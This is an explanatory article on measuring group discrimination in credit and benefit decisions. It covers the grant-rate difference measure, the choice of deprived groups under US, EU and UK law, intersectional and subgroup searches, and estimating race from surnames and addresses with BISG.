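# Measuring group discrimination in automated decisions about credit and benefits

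## Deprived and favoured groups, granted and rejected applicants

Measuring group discrimination means comparing how often two groups of people receive the good outcome of the same kind of decision, such as a bank's decision on loans or a public agency's decision on benefits. The comparison works the same way whether an official decides, a computer program decides, or an official follows a program's recommendation, because it needs only each person's group and whether they got what they applied for. These facts give four counts, the granted and rejected applicants in each group, and a widely used measure of discrimination is the difference between the fractions of applicants granted in the two groups. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2008 because they worried that programs that learn from past decisions would also learn the prejudices in them.

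### Datasets, labels and classifiers

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts from its records. These form a dataset, a table with one row for each past applicant and one column for each attribute, such as income, occupation or loan size. Another column holds the label, the outcome recorded for that person. The label is often the lender's own decision to approve or refuse the application. Early work on this subject relied on the German credit dataset, a public file on 1,000 bank account holders, in which the label is instead a good or bad credit class.

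A label can carry the bias of whoever produced it. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes an employment bureau that marks a match between candidate and job as successful if the company hires the candidate. If companies have systematically preferred white men for board positions, the labels reflect that preference, and a program that reproduces the labels accurately will reproduce the bias too.

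Such a program is a classifier. It uses a person's attributes to assign them to one of a few classes, here granted or rejected. It learns from the labelled rows which patterns connect attributes with labels, then applies those patterns to new applicants. Most classifiers can also produce a score for how likely the person is to belong in the good class. The lender sets a threshold on that score and grants the loan to everyone who reaches it. If scores run from 0 to 100, lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 lets in more applicants without changing the patterns the classifier has learned.

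### The four counts

To compare groups, the analyst also has to choose a sensitive attribute, such as sex, ethnicity or age, and the value of it that marks the group that may suffer discrimination. People with that value form the deprived group, and usually everyone else forms the favoured group. Kamiran and Calders, for example, merge all the remaining values of an attribute into one, so a column with six ethnic categories becomes a column with two. The analyst assigns the label "deprived" before calculating anything, and the calculation may show that the deprived group does just as well as the favoured group, or better.

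The outcome also has two values, one good and one bad. An application for a loan or a benefit is either granted or rejected. In a check for benefit fraud, the bad outcome is selection for investigation. Combining the two groups with the two outcomes gives four categories. *FAHT* (Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2019), a paper on decision-making programs that keep learning as new cases arrive, names them by group and outcome. If sex is the sensitive attribute and women are the deprived community, women who receive the benefit are deprived-granted (DG) and women who do not are deprived-rejected (DR). Men who receive it are favoured-granted (FG) and men who do not are favoured-rejected (FR).

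Take an invented lender with 1,000 loan applications, 400 from the deprived community and 600 from the favoured one:

| | Granted | Rejected | Total | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived community | 200 (DG) | 200 (DR) | 400 | 50% |
| Favoured community | 420 (FG) | 180 (FR) | 600 | 70% |
| Everyone | 620 | 380 | 1,000 | 62% |

The lender rejected 200 people from the deprived community and 180 from the favoured one, but these counts are misleading because the deprived community sent in far fewer applications. The grant rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who get the loan, corrects for this. It is 50% (200 out of 400) for the deprived community and 70% (420 out of 600) for the favoured one.

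### The grant-rate difference

Zhang and Ntoutsi subtract one rate from the other and call the result Disc:

Disc = FG/(FG + FR) − DG/(DG + DR)

For the invented lender this gives 420/600 − 200/400 = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, a gap of 20 percentage points. When Disc is zero, both communities have the same chance of a loan, a condition known as statistical parity. A positive value means that the favoured community does better, and a negative value means that the deprived community does. Anyone who starts from rejection rates instead finds the same 20 points, since the lender turns down 50% of one group and 30% of the other. (Dividing the rates instead of subtracting them gives a different picture of the same table, and whether a gap could be due to chance is a separate matter again.)

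Kamiran and Calders calculate how many rejected members of the deprived community would have to change places with granted members of the favoured community for the two grant rates to be equal. The number is Disc multiplied by the sizes of the two communities and divided by the total number of applicants. For a difference of 20 points, this is 0.20 × 400 × 600 / 1,000 = 48. The lender would then grant 248 of 400 applications from the deprived community and 372 of 600 from the favoured one. Both rates would be 62%, the overall rate, and the number of loans would still be 620.

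Kamiran and Calders define Disc for both the labels in a dataset and the predictions of a classifier. The formula is the same except for the column of outcomes the analyst counts. Disc describes the records when computed on labels and what the classifier would do when computed on predictions. Computing it on predictions does not require knowing whether they were right, so an analyst can use it for new applicants whose true outcomes are unknown.

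Disc on the labels can differ from Disc on a classifier's predictions, as Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants shows. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so Disc on the labels is 80% minus 40%, or 40 points. A classifier that scores the same ten people and uses a threshold of 50% selects exactly the six who got the job, so Disc on its predictions is also 40 points. Lowering the threshold to 35% adds a third woman, who scored 40%, but not the remaining man, who scored 30%. This raises the women's rate to 60% and lowers Disc on the predictions to 20 points, although the records and scores have not changed.

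To measure group discrimination, the analyst needs to know each person's sex or ethnicity, even if the classifier never had access to it. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for people who build such systems, points out that a firm that avoids collecting the sensitive attribute lowers its risk of using it unlawfully, but also loses much of its ability to find out whether its decisions discriminate.

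### Direct and indirect discrimination

A gap of 20 points can arise with or without a rule that mentions the group. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender refuses an applicant because she is black. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. US law calls the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an invented example of how a neutral rule can conceal discrimination. A lender's records contain no information on race, but they show that 95% of applicants from one New York neighbourhood end up in the bad credit class, against 25% in the whole city. Census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. If the applicants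 mirror the residents, at least 75 of every 80 black applicants, or about 94%, are in the bad class, even if every other applicant is too. A rule based on the neighbourhood would therefore affect black applicants there almost as much as a rule that explicitly targeted them. Refusing credit by area is called redlining.

### From discriminatory rules to fair classifiers

That example belongs to the line of research that produced the measure. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied the if-then rules that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases, extracts for tasks such as benefit or credit approval. They found that these rules can discriminate even after the attributes that name a protected group are deleted, because background knowledge such as a census can supply the missing information.

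Their measure was a ratio. If 25% of all New Yorkers in the data fall into the bad credit class but 75% of black New Yorkers do, adding "black" to the rule triples the rate, so the ratio is 3. In the published version of the longer article, Ruggieri (2010) and the same two co-authors call this ratio the extended lift. An analyst sets a limit, such as 3, and treats any rule that reaches it as discriminatory. The extended lift compares the group with everyone in the same setting, including the group itself, whereas Disc compares two groups that do not overlap. The invented lender rejects 50% of applicants from the deprived community and 38% of all applicants, so the extended lift is about 1.3.

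The earlier work searched past decisions for discriminatory rules. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders instead wanted a classifier that could learn from biased records and still decide without the bias. *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), their first paper on this problem, altered as few labels as possible before training. In tests on credit approval data, this significantly reduced discrimination in later predictions without much loss of accuracy. *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) defined the general problem as finding, for a labelled dataset and a sensitive attribute, a classifier that predicts well and does not discriminate on that attribute.

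Reducing a classifier's Disc can also reduce its accuracy. A classifier that reproduces the invented lender's 1,000 decisions perfectly has an accuracy of 100% and a Disc of 20 points. To bring Disc to zero while still granting 620 loans, it must depart from the records for at least 96 people, 48 in each group, which lowers its accuracy to 90.4%. Kamiran and Calders prove that, for a perfect classifier, the loss of accuracy rises linearly with the reduction in Disc. If the records contain the lender's prejudice, however, some of those 96 departures correct mistakes, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is then debatable.

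Kamiran and Calders's 2012 article also formally defines the terms "deprived" and "favored" community. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini had made the same point more cautiously by writing of potentially discriminated groups. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference between grant rates because its meaning is clear and intuitive, though they acknowledged that one could argue equally well for a ratio. Zhang and Ntoutsi kept the difference and the group names, and split each group into granted and rejected applicants to get the four counts.

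In data mining, "discrimination" also means telling classes apart, which is close to the word's Latin root. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* gives the possible confusion as one reason for using "unfairness" instead. Much of the later literature calls the same measures fairness measures.

### What a gap can and cannot establish

A Disc value of 20 points does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law, because the communities may differ in ways that bear on the decision. d'Alessandro and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves men more often than women overall, but approves men and women with the same income and credit score at equal rates. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders base their method on the observation that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of a gap, and that techniques that remove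 the whole gap overlook this.

Disc can also be computed when no single institution decided the outcomes. Zhang and Ntoutsi test their program on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,843 people and counts those who earn more than $50,000 a year as "granted". In this dataset, Disc between men and women is 19.45 points, almost the same as for the invented lender.

A gap between groups can have a statistical reason without having a lawful one. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that wants to know whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, but cannot observe this. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity as a stand-in would make the bank's risk estimates more accurate and its profits higher, but it would still be illegal.

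A Disc of zero also does not rule out discrimination within subgroups. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that credit approval may show no difference between men and women overall while older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. An analyst who computes only the overall figure will miss such cases.

How regulators respond to a gap between groups varies by country and over time, and US policy is changing. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in line with other federal agencies. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over changes to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, said in a press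 release that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections in the regulation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

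## Choosing the sensitive attribute and the deprived group

Before an analyst can calculate Disc, someone has to choose the sensitive attribute and decide which of its values marks the deprived community. Kamiran and Calders assume that the user supplies both, and give ethnicity and "Black" as an example. Anti-discrimination law lists attributes on which a lender or agency may not discriminate, but it usually doesn't identify the deprived group, because most of these protections cover every group. A ban on sex discrimination, for example, covers men as well as women. The analyst, or whoever orders the analysis, still has to pick the value.

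The choice of sensitive attribute can change the measured discrimination a great deal. In Kamiran and Calders' table of ten job applicants, Disc is 40 points for sex and 58 points for ethnicity, since five of the six natives got the job (83%) and one of the four non-natives did (25%).

### Protected grounds in the US, the EU and the UK

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress widened it in 1976, and the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, also covers race, colour, religion, national origin and age. The Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants because some or all of their income comes from a public assistance programme, or because they have in good faith used their rights under the consumer credit laws. An analyst of US loan data can therefore treat people on benefits as a deprived group, just as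 they would an ethnic minority.

In its official commentary on Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) extends these grounds to the people an applicant associates with. For instance, a creditor may not refuse a mortgage because of the neighbours' race. A white applicant who wants to buy in a mainly black area can therefore suffer race discrimination, even though a comparison based on the applicant's own race would place that applicant in the favoured group.

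Several EU laws list the grounds on which discrimination is prohibited. Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list that includes ethnic and social origin, language, property, disability, age and sexual orientation. For consumer loans, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) applies that list to the conditions for getting credit, and adds nationality and place of residence for people who live legally in the Union. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The older Directive 2000/43 covers only racial and ethnic origin.

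In Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. It has no equivalent of the American rule on public assistance, so a gap between benefit recipients and other applicants matters under the Act only if it also disadvantages a group the Act protects, such as disabled people.

### Nationality, ethnic origin and country of birth

Databases often record a person's nationality or country of birth but not their ethnic origin. These three attributes are not interchangeable, as a Danish car loan application shows. Ismar Huskic came from Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and had been a Danish national since 2000. When he and his partner applied for the loan, the lender asked him for a copy of his passport or residence permit because his driving licence gave a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association.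 It did not ask his Danish-born partner for one. Grouping applicants by nationality would put Huskic in the favoured community, although his country of birth placed him outside it.

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a borrower born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and EFTA countries. The Danish Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination, and a district court thought the discrimination was direct, but the Court of Justice of the European Union found neither. It reasoned that ethnic origin rests on several factors, such as language, religion and traditions, and that country of birth is at most one of them. It also would not presume that each state has a single ethnic origin. The court rejected the argument that the rule at least favoured ethnic Danes, because it required a disadvantage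 for people of a particular ethnic origin, and the lender applied the rule to everyone born outside those countries.

Read strictly, that reasoning would make a broad "born abroad" group almost useless for showing ethnic discrimination. The court has since taken a less strict view in a case about a Danish housing law. The law requires authorities to reduce public family housing in certain poor areas where more than half of the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own, as the court had held before. But a criterion that covers several ethnic origins can still be directly linked to ethnicity, and indirect discrimination can affect people of more than one ethnic origin.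 The court left it to the Danish judges to decide whether the law discriminates.

Directive 2000/43 protects foreign nationals against ethnic discrimination but does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality itself. Training material from ERA, the Academy of European Law, gives the example of Kamberaj, an Albanian long-term resident of Italy whose application for housing benefit the authorities in Bolzano rejected. The difference in treatment was based on his status as a non-EU national, so the directive did not apply. In Britain, such a difference would come under race. Queen Mary University of London gives its staff and students the example of a British passport holder with Chinese national origins, whom the Act protects because of those origins. In the US, Regulation B forbids a lender to refuse credit because an applicant comes from a particular country, but allows it to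 consider immigration status.

| | US credit law | EU law | UK Equality Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Covered through race, colour and national origin | Covered | Covered as part of race |
| Nationality | Country of origin protected, but immigration status may count | Outside Directive 2000/43; covered for consumer credit | Covered as part of race |
| Country of birth | Bears on national origin | One factor in ethnic origin, insufficient alone | Bears on national origins |
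| Age | Covered, with special rules for scoring | Covered by the Charter | Covered |
| Income from public assistance | Covered | Not listed | Not listed |

An analyst who compares migrants with natives should state which column in the data defines "migrant". The choice matters in practice for benefits agencies, as the Dutch disputes over the use of nationality in fraud checks show. If the question is about ethnic origin and the records don't include it, the analyst has to estimate it.

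### What a negative Disc means

Disc is negative when the group labelled "deprived" has the higher grant rate. If the labels are swapped for the invented lender, so that the 600 applicants with a 70% grant rate become the "deprived" group, Disc changes from +20 to −20 points even though the decisions are the same.

A negative Disc does not rule out discrimination against the designated group. Its applicants may be much stronger than those of the favoured community, and the lender may still hold them to a higher standard. Nor does a negative Disc prove discrimination against the favoured community, just as a positive one does not prove it against the deprived group, because the two groups' applicants may differ in strength.

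The choice of deprived group also sets the direction of a one-sided statistical test. Kamiran and Calders describe such a test for job applicants, with the null hypothesis that women do at least as well as men. A negative Disc can never refute that hypothesis, so checking whether men do worse requires a test in the other direction. This can matter legally. In 2011, as Kamiran and Calders recount, the Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite men's higher accident rates. An audit of those prices with women as the deprived group would have shown a negative gap.

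The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender consider an elderly applicant's age in the applicant's favour, so a negative Disc for the elderly may reflect a preference that the statute allows.

### Merging several groups into one

Disc compares two groups, while ethnicity, religion and age have many values. Suppose that the invented lender's 400 deprived applicants belong to two ethnic minorities, A and B, with 200 members each:

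| | Granted | Applicants | Grant rate | Gap to favoured community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority A | 70 | 200 | 35% | 35 points |
| Minority B | 130 | 200 | 65% | 5 points |
| A and B together | 200 | 400 | 50% | 20 points |
| Favoured community | 420 | 600 | 70% | 0 points |

The 20-point gap is the average of the two minorities' gaps, 35 and 5 points, weighted by group size, so it describes neither minority. Merging a small group into a large one can also hide the small group's treatment almost completely. If 20 of the 400 applicants came from a third minority and the lender rejected all of them, Disc would still be 20 points as long as 200 of the other 380 got loans.

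Kamiran and Calders' method of comparing one value with all the others causes a different distortion. If the analyst designates only minority B as deprived, the comparison group includes minority A. That group has 490 loans among 800 applicants, a rate of 61.25%, and Disc for B is −3.75 points. B has a lower loan rate than the favoured community but a higher one than the comparison group, because minority A, which has the lowest rate, pulls the group's rate down.

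One solution is to compare every value of the attribute with the best-off value. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2020) requires that a group's chance of an outcome not fall below a set fraction of the highest chance for any value of the same attribute. With the fraction set at four fifths, minority A fails because its 35% rate is half of the favoured community's 70%, while minority B passes because its 65% rate is about 0.93 of that 70%. The weakness is that a very small group can set the benchmark. If a fourth group had only three applicants and all of them got loans, the highest rate would be 100%, and even the favoured community's 70% would fail.

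Merging groups can be lawful and is sometimes sensible, particularly when the separate groups are too small to support any conclusions. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, two or more distinct racial groups can together form one. But an analyst can always add up separate counts later and cannot recover them from a merged column. Under a US change of May 2026, lenders that report data on small-business credit no longer have to use disaggregated categories for race and ethnicity, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's overview of Regulation B. A gap like minority A's could then be hidden within a broad category in the reported data.

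### Age cut-offs

Age has no natural pair of values, so somebody has to draw a line. Suppose that the same 1,000 applications, 620 of them granted, divide by age as follows:

| Age | Applicants | Granted | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 25 to 34 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 35 to 61 | 500 | 340 | 68% |
| 62 and over | 200 | 100 | 50% |

If the deprived community is everyone under 25, Disc is 24 points (64.4% against 40%). Raising the cutoff to 35 reduces Disc to 3 points, because the deprived community then includes the successful applicants in their late twenties and early thirties. If the deprived community is instead everyone aged 62 and over, Disc is 15 points.

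Regulation B sets the last of these cutoffs, defining "elderly" as 62 or older. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, the only protected ground allowed as a variable, as long as it does not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value. The definition of "negative" resembles the approach of Criado and colleagues. A weight is negative if it is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants, or less favourable than the weight for the non-elderly age class that the lender favours most. The regulation applies this test to scoring weights, but applying the same logic to grant rates would compare the elderly with applicants aged 25 to 34 and give a gap of 20 points.

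Other age cut-offs have less support. In their worked example on credit risk, Criado and colleagues use ten-year bands and then enter an exception that lets age affect the decision, on the ground that this is lawful in credit assessment. The user of their system supplies such exceptions, so the user's view of the law determines which gaps it reports as violations. An analyst who tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the largest gap is searching for a subgroup and so risks a false finding.

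### Intersecting groups

Even when every attribute has only two values, checking them one at a time can miss a stark pattern. Take a benefits agency with 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of sex and origin:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 100 of 100 granted | 0 of 100 granted | 50% |
| Migrants | 0 of 100 granted | 100 of 100 granted | 50% |
| Both origins | 50% | 50% | 50% |

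The agency rejects every migrant woman and every native man. Yet disc is zero for both sex and origin, because women and men have the same grant rate, and so do migrants and natives.

Real data rarely show the pattern this clearly, and milder forms are easy to miss. Among Kamiran and Calders' ten job applicants, all three native men got the job and neither of the two non-native women did. Discriminatory rules can also target a combination of attributes directly. Criado and colleagues describe a company that will not hire women with young children. Comparing applicants by sex alone would understate this discrimination because it would group these women with all other women.

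One remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. This works for the benefits agency, which would have only four groups. But each added attribute multiplies the number of groups, leaving fewer applicants in each. Two sexes, six ethnic categories and four age bands make 48 groups, so a lender with 1,000 applications would have an average of about 21 people per group.

Some researchers have tried to combine several attributes into one number. Bian, Luo and Xu (2024), in *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes*, point out that the common group measures handle only one two-valued attribute, and that they are easier to extend to several values of one attribute than to several attributes. For each value of an attribute, their measure finds the distance from each person with that value to the most similar person without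 it, judged by the non-sensitive attributes and the outcome. One version keeps the largest of these distances, and another takes the average. The procedure repeats this for every sensitive attribute and again takes the maximum or the average. It then compares the distance under a classifier's predictions with the distance under the recorded labels, to see how much disparity the learning added. The maximum version is stricter but more vulnerable to noisy data.

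The result is harder to explain to a court or a claimant than a gap in percentage points. The measure also considers the attributes one at a time, so it can miss patterns that involve a combination of them. If the benefits agency's 400 applicants are identical in every non-sensitive respect, each granted native woman perfectly matches a granted migrant man, who differs from her in both sex and origin. The rejected applicants match in the same way, so all distances are zero and the measure misses the pattern, as Disc does.

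### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

Instead of naming the deprived community in advance, an analyst can let a program look through the data for groups that do badly. The rule mining of Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini works this way. Written out as a formula, its measure is:

extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

Here A is the protected group, B the setting and C the bad outcome. The confidence, conf, is the share of people fitting the left side of the rule who got the outcome on the right. If a lender received 100 applications for car loans and rejected 20, conf(B → C) is 20%. If ten of the applications came from women over 60 and six of those were rejected, conf(A, B → C) is 60%. The extended lift is the ratio of the second confidence to the first, which is 3.

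The ten women also count in the denominator, so the ratio understates how much more often the lender rejected them than other applicants. The lender rejected 14 of the other 90, about 16%, and 60% is almost four times that. Researchers call this second ratio the selection lift.

The number of rules that count as discriminatory depends on the limit. Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, a doctoral dissertation that Pedreschi co-supervised, ran experiments with limits from 1.2 to 1.7, far below the 3 in the car-loan case. The tests on the German credit data, which has known coding errors, also required a rule to hold for at least 5% of the records, or about 50 people. This requirement, called minimum support, excludes rules that rest on a handful of cases and would have excluded the one about the ten older women.

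A later paper, *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019), searches the classifier instead of past decisions. It uses a difference, while Pedreschi and colleagues use a ratio. It takes the chance of a good decision for people with certain sensitive and other attributes, and subtracts the chance for people with the same other attributes whose sensitive ones are unknown. A difference above a chosen limit, in either direction, is a discrimination pattern. In one small example with a limit of 20 percentage points, the classifier passes for the groups as a whole, with differences of 9 and 11 points, and for people whose attributes are all known, with differences of at most 17. It fails for someone who has disclosed the sensitive attribute but left one other attribute blank, where the difference is 22.5 points.

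The number of possible patterns grows very quickly, so the program skips branches of the search once it can prove that no pattern in them exceeds the limit. On the German credit data it examined as few as one pattern in several million. The largest differences often occur in very small groups. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among American defendants, the biggest difference was 42 points, for a combination of sex, race, marital status, age and two details of the case that covered 0.02% of people. Choi and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by how far the classifier's probabilities would have to shift for the pattern to disappear, which takes the size of the group into account. The top pattern on that ranking, married people over 30, had a difference of 19 points and covered 3.33% of people.

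Group size does not remove the problem of false finds. If every car-loan applicant had the same 20% risk of rejection, six or more rejections in a group of ten would happen by chance in roughly one group in 160. Such a result among older women would be fairly strong evidence that they faced a higher risk if the analyst had set out to check that group. It would be weak evidence if the analyst had found the group by searching 500 groups of ten, because chance alone would produce about three such results. A search can easily cover more than 500 groups. Two sexes, six ethnic categories, four age bands and five types of loan yield 629 subgroups, including those defined by only some of the attributes.

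Statisticians can demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, for example by dividing the usual 5% error limit by the number of groups. With 500 groups the limit falls to 0.01%, and the result for the older women, at about 0.6%, no longer passes, even if the lender does discriminate against them. A better method, where there is enough data, is to search one half of the records and test the groups found there on the other half, or on next year's applications. The second test then covers only a few groups, so its limit can be less strict.

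A user who searches for deprived groups must still choose the sensitive attributes. In both Pedreschi and colleagues' rules and Choi and colleagues' patterns, the user marks these attributes first, and the program looks only for combinations that involve them. Without this step, a search for every badly treated group would also find people with low incomes or many unpaid debts, whom a lender usually has an ordinary reason to refuse.

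## Estimating group membership when it is not recorded

Calculating Disc requires knowing each applicant's group, which many lenders and agencies don't record, often because the law stops them from asking. An analyst can estimate each person's group from information such as surname and address, or request group totals from an organization that has the missing data. Auditors of American credit usually estimate, and errors in these estimates carry over into the measured gap.

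### Limits on collecting sensitive data

In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race or ethnicity for credit other than mortgages. For mortgages, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect and report both. Comparing outcomes by race is therefore simple for home loans, but lenders don't have the data to do it for car loans. In its 2014 paper *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, the CFPB gives this lack of data as its reason for using substitute information. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, see a basic tension here, since rules meant to ensure fairness restrict the data needed to test for it.

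In the European Union, the obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so a European agency can usually calculate Disc for those. Article 10(5) of the AI Act at first made an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for benefits. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses that article and the underlying conflict between non-discrimination and data protection law.

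The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a wider permission, Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission now also covers organisations that use those systems, such as a bank that buys a scoring program, and the providers and users of other AI systems. All of them must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record why. They must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

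Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. It covers only AI systems and models, so it does not help agencies whose officials make decisions by hand. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a narrow permission with robust safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists the resulting provision among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate. The conditions carry over from the old article, so the main change is that many more organisations can now use the permission.

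### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

The best-known way to estimate group membership is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Health researchers published it in 2009 to study disparities in care, and the CFPB later adopted it for fair lending work on products other than mortgages.

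The analyst first looks up the surname in a Census Bureau list, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each group. The analyst then places the address in a small census area and works out, for each group, what share of its whole population lives there. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group and divides by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

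P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is the group, s is the surname, g is the area, and the sum in the denominator runs over all groups. For example, an applicant's surname might give a 30% probability of belonging to the deprived community and a 70% probability of belonging to the favoured one. The applicant's area holds 4% of the deprived population and 1% of the favoured population. The products are 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012 and 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which sum to 0.019, so the probability that the applicant belongs to the deprived community is 0.012/0.019, or about 63%.

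The 4% and 1% are the shares of the deprived and favoured groups who live in the area, not the groups' shares of its residents. If the deprived population numbers 100,000 and the favoured one 900,000, the area has 4,000 deprived and 9,000 favoured residents, so about 31% of its residents are deprived. The surname alone gives a 30% probability that a person is deprived, and the area alone gives 31%. Together they give 63%, because each is well above the deprived group's 10% share of the whole population and BISG treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

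The exact formula would use the share of people *with this surname* in each group who live in the area. BISG uses the share of the whole group, which is the same only if surname and place are independent given race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. For example, if the favoured people with this surname are mostly one extended family, and 4% of them live in the area instead of 1%, the correct probability is 30%, not 63%.

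Applicants may also differ from the general population that the census describes. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) report in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that Hispanic people made up 45.1% of the Los Angeles area's population but 17.4% of its mortgage applicants in 2023. Asian and Pacific Islander people made up 16.8% of the population and 31.4% of the applicants.

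*Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) tested BISG on mortgage data and found that it predicted applicants' self-reported race better than surname or place alone. The CFPB relied on such estimates in a series of car loan cases that began in 2013, when Ally Bank had to pay borrowers $80 million. Critics called the method junk science. NADA, the American car dealers' association and an interested party, cited a study that found the bureau's method overestimated the number of African-Americans by 41%. *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Rata Associates, reports that in the bureau's own test, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by only 4%. The federal government has since narrowed its lending rules, but insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering tests based on inferred race.

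### From probabilities to a gap

BISG gives each person's probability of belonging to a group, but Disc is calculated from counts. One solution is to assign each person to their most likely group. Another is to count each person fractionally, so that an applicant with a 63% probability of belonging to the deprived group counts as 0.63 of a deprived applicant and 0.37 of a favoured one. Both methods can misstate the gap even when every probability is correct.

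Suppose that the invented lender's 1,000 applicants live in two halves of a city. In the north, each applicant has a 70% probability of belonging to the deprived community, and in the south 10%. The probabilities are accurate, so the 400 deprived applicants divide into 350 in the north and 50 in the south. The lender grants 50% of deprived and 70% of favoured applications wherever people live:

| | Deprived | Favoured | Granted | Grant rate |
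|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 350 | 150 | 280 | 56% |
| South | 50 | 450 | 340 | 68% |
| Both | 400 | 600 | 620 | 62% |

Assigning people to their likeliest group labels everyone in the north "deprived" and everyone in the south "favoured". The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 because each label includes people from both groups. The 56% rate for people labelled "deprived" is 70% of the true deprived rate plus 30% of the true favoured rate. Xin and colleagues show that, for any number of groups, the figure for each estimated group is an average of the true groups' figures, weighted by how many people from each true group received that label.

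Weighting does worse here. It credits the deprived community with 70% of the loans in the north and 10% of those in the south, which is 230 loans and a rate of 57.5%. The favoured rate comes to 65%, and Disc to 7.5 points. The method fails because it gives both groups in each area the same grant rate, so it misses any gap between neighbours. The missing part of Disc is

average of p(1 − p)d / π(1 − π)

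where p is a person's probability of belonging to the deprived community, d is the true gap between the groups among people with that probability, and π is the deprived share of all applicants. For the lender this is 0.15 × 20 / 0.24 = 12.5 points. Weighting is correct when d is zero, which means that race makes no difference to the outcome once surname and place are known. It understates Disc if, on average, deprived applicants do worse than favoured applicants with the same probability, and overstates it if they do better.

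A third method fits a straight line through the grant rates and extends it to probabilities of 0% and 100%. The rate falls by 12 points as the probability rises from 10% to 70%, so the line reaches 70% at one end and 50% at the other, and the gap is exactly right. But this depends on the lender treating people alike wherever they live. If it instead grants 50% of all applications from the north and 74% of those from the south, regardless of group, the total is still 620 loans and the results are very different:

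| True pattern | True Disc | Likeliest group | Weighting | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates depend on group only | 20 | 12 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Rates depend on area only | 15 | 24 | 15 | 40 |

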